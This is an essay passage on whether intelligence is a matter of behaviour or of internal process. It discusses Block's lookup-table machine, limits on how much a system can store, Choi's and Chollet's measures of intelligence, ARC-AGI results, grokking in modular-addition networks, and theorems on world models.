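In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque thinks the size of the table matters much more than such replies suggest. He uses addition as his example because we understand exactly what it involves, which we don't for conversation.

Someone who cannot add sits in a room with an enormous book, Book A. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and want the sums. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach the entry with the answer. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding, even if they memorise the book. But Book A needs an entry for each of 10^200 possible lists. Even on Levesque's generous figure of 10^100 atoms in the universe (the usual estimate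 is nearer 10^80), every atom would have to store 10^100 numbers.

Book B is a short pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left, writing down one digit and carrying the rest. The reader need not know that he is dealing with numbers, but Levesque says that anyone who learns this procedure has learned to add. He also considers some books in between:

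| Book | What the reader looks up | Stored sums | Is the reader adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The answer to the whole list | 10^200 | No, but the book cannot exist |
| B | Sums of two single digits | 100 | Yes |
| C | Sums of two ten-digit numbers, used repeatedly | 10^20 | Yes |
| D | Sums of two two-digit numbers, used repeatedly | 10,000 | Yes |

Book C was at the limit of what anyone could build when Levesque wrote. Using it still counts as adding, because its reader breaks the problem into parts and combines the results, treating each ten-digit number as if it were a single digit. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, he could look up the answer in the same table in one step, and he would not be adding. The test is therefore whether the reader has a procedure that would extend, with little change, to lists of any length, not whether he uses a table.

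Levesque argues that once the table is too big to store, the only alternative is to break the numbers up and work out the answer piece by piece, and we would call any method of doing that addition. Conversation is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers, so he thinks it is even less plausible that anything could fake it.

The argument is weaker for conversation than for addition. We can see that every compact procedure that gives the right sums is a way of adding, but nobody has shown that every compact procedure for holding a conversation is a way of thinking. The lookup table's size rules it out, but much smaller unintelligent methods might exist.

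### How long a table could keep talking

Another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber, concedes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that Block's machine is logically possible, and works out the longest conversation that a physically possible version could sustain.

A few good conversations do not prove a general capacity, since a machine might have stored just those. Interrogators can guard against this by asking unpredictable questions and repeating the test. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. Shieber calculates that its chance of doing so in at least 75 of 100 randomly chosen conversations is less than 1 in 500. For at least 750 of 1,000, the chance is less than 1 in 10^27. A table that passes repeated tests must therefore contain replies for a large share of all possible conversations, including ones that never take place.

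The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Ordinary written English carries about one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. So doubling the size of a table lets it talk for only one more character. Shieber's estimate of the largest possible table runs as follows:

- A bit of information needs a space at least 10^−35 metres across, so a cubic metre can hold at most about 10^105 bits.
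- The part of the universe that could affect any one place has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres.
- The universe can therefore store at most about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.
- It takes roughly 670 doublings to reach 10^200, so the table runs out after about 670 characters, or 140 words.

That is less than a minute at a normal speaking rate. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would be only about 800 words, or four minutes.

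*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) tightens the limit on how long a lookup table could keep up a conversation. With more exact figures, the limit is 36.6 seconds, or 37.2 if the universe were ten times older. But the machine also has to fetch its answers, and no signal travels faster than light, so distant parts of the table are useless. This reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, whatever the age of the universe. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. At the same density, one the size of a human head would last about three.

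Work in quantum gravity suggests that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, even if the matter inside is infinitely divisible. On that basis, the lookup table could cover at most about 18 seconds of conversation.

Levesque's and Shieber's arguments compare the number of entries a table needs with the number that could exist, so they do not depend on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard for computers. A faster way of searching the table would make no difference, because the table would still be too large to store. Shieber borrows the idea of repeated random questioning from complexity theory and illustrates it with a network puzzle that he assumes is hard to solve, but the limit on storage does not depend on that assumption.

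### Whether the machine is really unintelligent

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that its linguistic behaviour shows this and that its inner processes are irrelevant. He compares its answers to the words of a suitor who recites romantic poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. The suitor's brain may work like a poet's, but he is only repeating someone else's words.

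Whether this rescues the performance view depends on what "behaviour" includes. If it means outputs in the sense used here, the machine's behaviour is faultless for an hour, since every reply is one that a sensible person might give. Ben-Yami needs a broader sense, in which reciting someone else's words and saying the same words oneself are different behaviours. That is a natural way to talk, and it doesn't require looking inside anyone's head. But it depends on where the words came from, which is not an output either, so premise 3 would still be false. The broader sense also leaves the accidental table unexplained, because nobody supplied its answers.

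McDermott questions whether the table must lack intelligence. He agrees that a table filled in by actors would be a cheat, no better than letting the actors answer the interrogator after a delay. But suppose that scientists had an accurate, intelligent computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often make code faster by writing out a repeated instruction several times, so that the computer need not keep checking whether to repeat it. McDermott shows that a very long series of such changes would turn the model, limited to an hour's conversation, into a lookup table without changing any of its replies. He sees no plausible point at which it would stop being intelligent. On his account, the table is as intelligent as the model but runs for less time.

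The lack of a clear stopping point is not decisive, since a man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald even though no single strand makes the difference. More importantly, the changes move the computation from the conversation to the preparation. A computer has to work out what the model would say in every possible conversation to fill in the table, so nothing is left to work out when the interrogator asks a question. One could say that the table echoes the model, much as Block's original table echoes its programmers.

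Pelczar also rejects the verdict. He identifies thinking with how the signals a brain sends depend on those it receives, so on his view the body controlled by spreadsheets would think. This is consistent, and it shows that Block can't assume everyone agrees. McDermott is also right that people tend to judge the machine by picturing a clerk with a list, which is a poor guide because the machine would be larger than the universe.

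A better reason to side with Block than that picture is that the machine has no single belief behind its related answers. When a person learns that the trains are on strike, that one belief changes her answers to many questions about journeys, meetings and lunch. In the table, somebody would have to rewrite each of those answers separately.

### Ruling out exponential search

The obvious repair is to add a condition to the definition. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert a constant threat, the exponential explosion of search. Someone could therefore say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly *without* such an explosion. Block notes first that this concedes his main point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. He then presents a dilemma about what the condition means:

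- If it means *postponing* the explosion for long enough to finish the task, some version of the table might meet it, and an unintelligent machine would count as intelligent.
- If it means *avoiding* the explosion altogether, human beings might fail. Our own methods may also become unmanageable on long enough tasks, and work only because ordinary tasks are short.

Shieber's version of the condition largely escapes this dilemma. He requires a system to reply sensibly in conversations too long for a table of the system's own size to cover. People easily meet this requirement, however badly they might do on some immensely long task, and no table can meet it. Block also calls the added condition ad hoc, but Shieber replies that it identifies precisely what was wrong with the machine: it had memorised its answers. The condition still concerns the inside of the system, but Shieber adds that an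 interrogator can check it from outside, given the physical limit on storage.

Block describes a second machine that no limit on storage would rule out. A computer starts with the position, speed and charge of every particle in a person's body and calculates how they will all move. It works out what her fingers would type and makes a robot type the same thing. The same equations work for an hour or a year, so the program need not grow explosively as it runs for longer. When the person does philosophy, the robot produces the same philosophy, but Block thinks it is only calculating the paths of particles. He says much the same of robots that simulate her nerve cells or her psychology, although he admits that he gives only part of an argument.

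These cases are much less convincing than the table. The table leaves out almost everything that happens in a person between question and answer, whereas the particle machine tracks all of it in far more detail than any psychologist would need. If physical organisation is what matters, it is hard to say what the machine lacks. Block's comments suggest that it only manipulates *descriptions* of thinking, but he would have to explain why manipulating a complete and constantly updated description is not a way of thinking. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that his claim about the robot that simulates a person's psychology went too far.

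### What the argument refutes

Shieber compares two views of intelligence. Some people think it is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a schoolboy can fake all the symptoms. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect conversation, because speaking like that is what fluency is. The lookup table supports the first view. If Block's verdict on it is correct, sensible conversation is a symptom of intelligence, and it is false to define intelligence as sensible conversation.

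But a symptom of intelligence can be extremely reliable. No one will ever encounter a lookup table that can talk about anything for an hour, so a long, unrestricted conversation almost completely rules one out. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024), who agrees that such a machine would not be thinking, suggests limiting a machine's memory to about ten times that of a human. A table of that size would run out of answers within seconds. Numerical measures that penalise storage apply a similar idea by giving a lower score to systems that store more.

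The evidence is less specific about what is happening inside a system that can converse. Shieber says that he has answered only one objection to Turing's test, and that another might succeed. There could be compact methods of conversation that we would not want to call thinking if we understood them. Some theorists try to prove that competent behaviour requires particular structures inside a system, but the size of a lookup table doesn't establish any such requirement.

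Block does not supply the missing account either. He says that his machine lacks "richness" of information processing, and that richness may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits he cannot say much more. He thinks he does not have to, because if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without knowing what life is. This reply is fair to someone who offers a definition, and enough to make premise 3 false. It does not show that intelligent systems form a real kind, because things that are not paper clips need not have anything in common. Block doubts that any one kind of processing, beyond a minimum of richness, produces all intelligent behaviour. He also doubts that the unintelligent machines that could pass the test would share an interesting kind of processing, since the table and the particle simulator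 work in completely different ways.

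## Storing answers and working them out

Block's conversation table has to store far more than a person who gives the same replies, and Levesque's impossible book has to store far more than the pamphlet that gives the same sums. Perhaps being intelligent means getting many correct answers from little stored material. That would be a physical property of the system rather than of its outputs, and premise 3 of the argument from shared mechanism rules out differences of that kind.

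### Answers per bit

Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this idea into a number that he calls intelligence density:

*I* = log₂ *N* / *C*

- *N* is the number of independent outputs that the system can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help anyone to describe the other more briefly.
- *C* is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its program and its data. Scrap paper that it uses while working does not count.

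The independence condition prevents trivial variations from counting as separate outputs. Water flows down a 31-degree slope much as it flows down a 30-degree one, so Choi counts about one output for a river and assigns it a density near zero.

The way the density changes as inputs get longer matters more to Choi than its value. A system *memorises* if its description grows with the number of its outputs. It *knows* a domain, such as multiplication, if its description stays the same size while the number of outputs grows without limit. His own examples give these figures:

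| System | *C*, in bits | log₂ *N* | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of single-digit products | 700 | 6.6 | 0.0095 |
| Table of products for 100 × 100 numbers | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| General procedure, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| General procedure, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |
| Adder built for *n*-bit numbers | proportional to *n* | 2*n* | the same for every *n* |
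| Table of 100-word conversations | about 10^403 | about 1,300 | about 10^−400 |

Each entry in the multiplication tables takes about 7 bits. The larger table needs a hundred times as much storage as the smaller one but only doubles log₂ *N*, so its density is lower. (Choi prints its density as 0.00005, apparently a slip.) The general procedure keeps the small table and adds about 100 bits of rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. There are about 10^(2*n*) pairs of *n*-digit numbers, so log₂ *N* is about 6.6*n*, while *C* stays at 800 bits.

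The adder falls between these cases. It is far smaller than a table, but adding numbers twice as long takes roughly twice as many gates. Choi therefore says that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition. The conversation table stores one reply for each sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10^400 replies of about 1,300 bits each.

The larger multiplication table and the general procedure give the same answers to every problem the table covers. But anyone who looked inside them could predict that only the procedure can solve 214 × 385, which the table doesn't cover. So the difference between storing and computing answers is physical, and knowing it helps predict behavior nobody has observed yet.

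### Copiers, enzymes and calculators

Choi's formula does not require correct outputs. He says that a system with growing density and wrong answers is a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser, not an unintelligent one. On the formal definition, a program that merely copies its input therefore counts as knowing, and so does a cliff that echoes shouts. Choi does not discuss this odd consequence. The program might be 50 bits long. Inputs of *n* bits give it 2^*n* possible outputs, most of them unrelated to one another, so its density is *n*/50, which grows without limit as *n* increases.

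He discusses a source of truly random numbers, which also passes, and says that correctness determines whether such a capacity is directed at a domain. By the same reasoning, the copier would not count as a multiplier. But it copies perfectly, and because its program is shorter, it has a higher density than the multiplication procedure for inputs of the same length. The measure shows how compactly a system covers a domain, even when covering it is trivial.

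The choice of domain affects the result in less contrived cases too. Chess has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so Choi has to imagine larger and larger boards to classify a chess engine as knowing. The level of description also matters. Choi treats a brain that produces sentences as a different system from the same brain considered as a mass of folding proteins. He compares this with physics, where quarks, nuclei and atoms each have their own quantities. He is right that measuring a network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 changes the density only by a constant factor.

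Changing what counts as an output causes more trouble. Trypsin, a digestive enzyme, cuts protein chains almost exclusively after two of the twenty standard amino acids. It applies this rule to chains of any length, including synthetic ones that no animal has ever eaten, and different chains generally yield different fragments. If the fragments count as outputs, digestion produces the correct output for each chain at the molecular level. If intelligence were nothing more than Choi's property, the gut would therefore have some intelligence.

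A pocket calculator is harder to classify. If its circuits handle all eight digits at once, it is a fixed-width adder and does not know addition. But some calculators repeat one routine for each digit and stop only when their memory is full. They resemble Choi's main example of knowing, a man who can only add single digits and carry, but who can work out any product with enough paper. The calculator's limited memory is like having very little paper. Choi counts whatever drives the repetition as part of a system, yet he treats both the paper and the loop as external to the man. Whether the calculator qualifies therefore depends on its wiring and on where we draw its boundary, much as it did for Barack and Jaegle's man with the notebook.

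A strict critic could also object that no physical device handles inputs of unlimited length. Choi replies that a sufficiently long input is enough in practice, because any stored answers will have run out. This seems fair and is close to what Shieber said about long conversations. The main weakness is that computing answers instead of storing them is too common to distinguish intelligence from other abilities.

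### Chollet on acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill from the process of acquiring it, so he would not call even the best multiplication procedure intelligent. Much as Block did with the conversation table, he credits a hand-written program's success to the engineer who wrote it; on this view, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

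He argues that developers can give a system skill either by building in knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying enormous numbers of examples. A program might store situations from a video game and treat each new one like the most similar stored situation. With enough examples it could master the game, but its ability to generalise would remain as slight as before. Skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it.

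On Chollet's definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the shortest solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, divided by the length of that solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that would still be missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that fits the training examples. The full formula averages over possible courses of training and over tasks, and gives more weight to the tasks we value.

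In an invented example, two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its score is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs experience of 0.5, so its score is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. A program that contains the whole solution from the start scores zero, because the task's difficulty is zero for that program.

Chollet also gives a reason not to equate intelligence with compact storage. In his example, two points on a line have labels: −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One learner might adopt the short rule that positive numbers are true. Another might store both points and give each new point the label of the nearest stored one. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the rule gives the wrong answer and the stored points give the right one. The example shows that the shortest description of past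 data may leave out something that matters later. It does not show that storing is generally better, because other points would favour the rule.

His definition doesn't produce a sharp category either. He calls intelligence a spectrum, rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale, and thinks researchers should measure machines on tasks relevant to humans. The immune system also acquires new responses from very little experience, and it scores poorly mainly because we don't include its tasks in the tests.

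*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, is an awkward case for a long-term version of that definition. Two years after the surgery, he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. He could still work out what a new question required while it was in front of him. *PotARCin* (2026) takes Chollet's "skill acquisition" in this short-term sense, as inferring a rule from a few examples within a task.

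### Current results on ARC-AGI

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's formula cannot be calculated exactly. As a practical substitute, he designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, counting and geometry. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

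ARC-AGI-2 consists of harder puzzles of the same sort. ARC-AGI-3 uses turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures how much experience a player needs by counting their actions the first time they play a game.

The best models have now practically solved all three tests. ARC Prize's *Results* page, from the organisation that runs them, includes these scores:

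| Model and date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

Progress has been fast. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports.

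The September model GPT-6 Astra also matched people in efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions Astra took on each level with the median among people who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even on games that machines could finish.

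Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of life.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the worry that such tests measure only skill at one kind of puzzle. GPT-5.6's scores on the first two tests support this, since it solved over 90% of the puzzles but hardly any of the games. The newest models do well at both, although the set-up may explain some of the improvement.

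A model cannot succeed at games it has never seen by recalling stored answers. But the number of actions it takes measures only its experience within a game, while Chollet's formula also counts what it gained from training on vast amounts of text. Nobody has measured that contribution for these models. The results therefore show that the models can learn unfamiliar games from very little play, but they do not show how intelligent the models are by Chollet's full definition.

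### A network that stopped memorising

Small networks trained on *modular addition* are useful for studying how networks store and compute answers, because researchers have worked out how some of them do the task. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. A network could memorise the answers for all 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, but a single rule also gives every answer.

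In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of these pairs. It soon answered all of the roughly 3,830 training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. Others had reported it the year before, but Nanda and his colleagues worked out what the network had learned to do.

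To add *a* and *b*, the network treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. It converts each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, *wa* or *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number.
2. It combines them with the formulas taught in school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
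3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

One circle would not be reliable enough. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn. But with *k* = 35 the same answer scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and this wrong one gets about 1.4.

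To check this account, Nanda and his colleagues removed the five frequencies (the waves with these values of *k*), and performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance.

The network changed more gradually than its accuracy did. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it built the trigonometric procedure, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Then it lost the memorised material, and accuracy jumped. Training penalised large weights (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the trigonometric procedure needs smaller weights than memorising does. Networks trained without this penalty or some similar pressure never switched to the procedure.

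Networks can generalise without memorising first. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks to add on a 97-hour clock, using only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs of numbers, because networks trained on a larger share generalise without the delay.

A copy of the 2023 network saved after 1,400 passes and another saved after 14,000 have the same design and answer all the training pairs correctly, so testing them on those pairs can't distinguish them. But the first mostly relies on stored answers, while the second works them out, and testing them on the roughly 8,900 pairs that neither was trained on reveals the difference.

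A defender of the performance view can accept all this, because outputs include what a system *would* do, and the two copies differ in that. The defender needs another answer when no new inputs are left. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), Jianliang He, Leda Wang and colleagues trained networks to add hours on a 23-hour clock, using all 529 possible pairs. The networks still developed a procedure based on waves. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the errors of individual neurons cancelled out, much as in a majority vote.

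A list of 529 sums would give exactly the same outputs as one of these networks. Unlike Block's table, the list would fit on a page, so the reply that such a table could never exist does not apply. Because the mechanisms differ, deleting one line from the list would spoil one answer, whereas damaging a frequency that many answers rely on can spoil many. For addition, at least, premise 3 is false even when both systems are small and easy to build.

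These networks also show a problem with Choi's measure. He suggests using the total size of a neural network's weights as *C*, but the 2023 network had over 200,000 weights both before and after grokking, so its *C* did not change when it stopped memorising. A table of all 12,769 answers would need fewer than 90,000 bits, less than the network's weights take up. The total size of the weights therefore misses the difference the measure is meant to detect. Other physical measures do better. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts the length of the delay partly from how much larger in magnitude the weights are in the memorising solution than in the general one.

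Systems that compute the same answer can use different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different training settings produce different circuits for the same sums.

### How language models add

A large language model can use the same procedure for several tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked the model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places round the circle in which it represents months. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of a layer. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours.

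To test this, they copied part of the model's internal state while it was working on "6 + 8 =" into a run on a different question about months. The model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, a plain sum came out as 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never as a month. They could also change the model's answers about months by adjusting features they had identified using only plain addition. A finding about one ability carried over to others because the same mechanism produced them.

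The model still made mistakes with the shared mechanism. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it answered 82% of questions about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours, and most mistakes came when the count passed the end of a cycle. Even when it got a question about months wrong, it had often found the right sum, so its final answers understated how well it could add. For "twenty months after October", for example, it might reach 30 and then fail to convert this to June.

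Researchers disagree about how far language models add by a general method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for different digit positions in a wide range of models, and argues that the models add by combining structured steps. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes contrary evidence that some models that were good at ordinary sums did poorly when researchers replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to *A* + *B* and *B* + *A*. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that models can share wave-like number representations and still differ fundamentally in the functional structure they have learned, so these representations alone do not show whether a model uses a general method.

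Both sides may be partly right. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute at once to a language model's answer. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for one another. Some jurors reason well and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury delivers a single verdict. A poor procedure may override a sound one, and a correct answer may come from several shortcuts that happen to agree.

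They also explain why this matters to someone who has to rely on the answer. Suppose a doctor consults a model about an unusual patient, and the model has diagnosed 95% of past cases correctly. The doctor needs to know how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the disease, which the doctor doesn't yet know. The doctor therefore has grounds to trust the new diagnosis only if something inside the model stays the same from one case to the next.

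If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a language model may both recall and compute within a single answer, so it is a mistake to ask whether the model as a whole stores its answers or computes them. An adult who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper also does both, recalling that 7 × 6 is 42 and working out the rest.

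## Whether broad competence requires a model of the world inside

A doctor who reads a language model's diagnosis cannot see the process that produced it, but she would not need to if good enough performance guaranteed a certain internal organisation. The performance view and the process view would then agree in practice, because any system with the right outputs would also have the right process. Block's conversation machine is a counterexample, but nobody could build it. Several theorists have tried to prove that controlling or acting on the world does require a certain internal organisation.

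They hope to find a *world model* inside, roughly something that represents a system's surroundings and can be used to work out what would happen next. People seem to have world models. Someone who has lived in a flat for years can cross it in the dark, and can also say which way to turn if a wardrobe blocks the hall.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, concluded that a brain that is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment. Their set-up has three parts, which a heated house can illustrate:

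- *S* is the state of the system, such as the weather outside.
- *R* is the regulator's action, such as a heater setting.
- *Z* is the outcome that *S* and *R* jointly produce, such as the temperature indoors.

A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure unpredictability by entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Their proof has two steps:

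1. Suppose that in the same weather the heater sometimes runs high and sometimes low, and the indoor temperature differs as a result. Always using the setting that gives the more common temperature would lower the entropy. So an optimal regulator never produces two different outcomes from one state.
2. An optimal regulator might still alternate between settings that give the same temperature. This variation achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator has one setting for each state.

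The simplest optimal regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). This is all Conant and Ashby mean when they call the regulator a model. They also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, though these are unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a device that only copied its input would qualify as a model of a very complicated system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator that did the same thing in every state could also qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Low entropy is an odd standard of success too, since a heater that kept the house at 45 °C all year would meet it perfectly.

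Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accepts these cases but proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model. This result is too general to help separate intelligence from other abilities, since it would also apply to a cow keeping its blood at a steady temperature.

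### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator must actually construct a model. For example, a courier might explore an unfamiliar town in the morning and learn only in the afternoon which deliveries to make. Since he doesn't know which streets will matter, the notes in his small notebook have to work for any deliveries he might be given.

Wentworth's conditions are that:

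- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator must carry some of it from the first stage to the second;
- the regulator carries as little information as it can without making worse decisions;
- the later information can pose many different problems, so that any two different conclusions about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them.

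The fourth condition prevents the courier from leaving out anything that might matter, and the third prevents him from keeping anything else. Wentworth proves that the courier's notes must then be equivalent to the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible state of the system given the first-stage information. The notes can be in any code, so a sketch map and a list of directions would both work if they preserved the same distinctions.

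This is a much better sense of "model", but the result holds only if storage inside the system is scarce, much as Shieber needed a limit on storage to rule out the conversation table. With an unlimited notebook, the courier could make good decisions without a model by writing down everything he saw and drawing no conclusions until the afternoon. Real systems also make imperfect decisions and keep more notes than they need, and the proof does not cover systems that only come close to the ideal.

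### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, assume less about the agent. They present their theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations. Their assumptions are:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
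- Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent sees the current state and does not choose at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal made of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, or an either-or combination of such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's depth.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. A δ of 0 means that it is perfect, and a δ of 0.5 that it may do only half as well.

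A goal here is a condition that someone gives the agent to bring about. The world model is the list of probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can approximate these probabilities.

A stiff door shows how. It has two states, shut and open, and a robot can push or pull it. A push opens the shut door 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it shut. A pull always shuts the open door. Pushing the open door or pulling the shut one changes nothing. An investigator who does not know the 70% figure can find it as follows:

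1. Starting with the door open, she gives the robot an either-or goal about its next ten pushes on the shut door. The robot succeeds if it begins with a push and the door then opens on at most *k* of the ten tries, or if it begins with a pull and the door opens on more than *k*.
2. She notes only the robot's first move, which commits it to one of the two alternatives.
3. She repeats this for each *k* from 0 to 10 and looks for the point at which the first move changes.

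| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Pull |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Pull |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push |

A perfect robot switches at *k* = 7, so the investigator estimates the probability as 7/10. Ten tries give only a rough estimate, because any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. A robot with a δ of 0.5 might switch only at 6, 7 or 8, because at any other point the worse alternative would be less than half as likely to succeed as the better one. The investigator completes the model by repeating the procedure for the other combinations of state and action.

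If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

A goal with ten tries has a depth of 21, since each try involves two sub-goals and the first move adds one. The error for a perfect robot at the door is then at most 0.14. With 1,000 tries it is at most 0.014, and even a robot with a δ of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.02. Mediocre success at very long tasks can therefore reveal as much about the environment as perfect success at shorter ones.

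Agents that look only one step ahead, by contrast, need to know which action is best but not how good it is. If the robot pushes when its goal is to have the door open after the next move, an observer can infer that pushing is no worse than pulling, but a push might work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on all such one-step goals puts no limits on any single probability.

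They also tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, yet the procedure still worked. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. But the researchers had designed these agents to plan with an explicit model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but it does not test whether agents acquire a model when none is built in.

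*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For the latter, δ must be below 0.5, because in the door example a robot that tossed a coin for its first move would always have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

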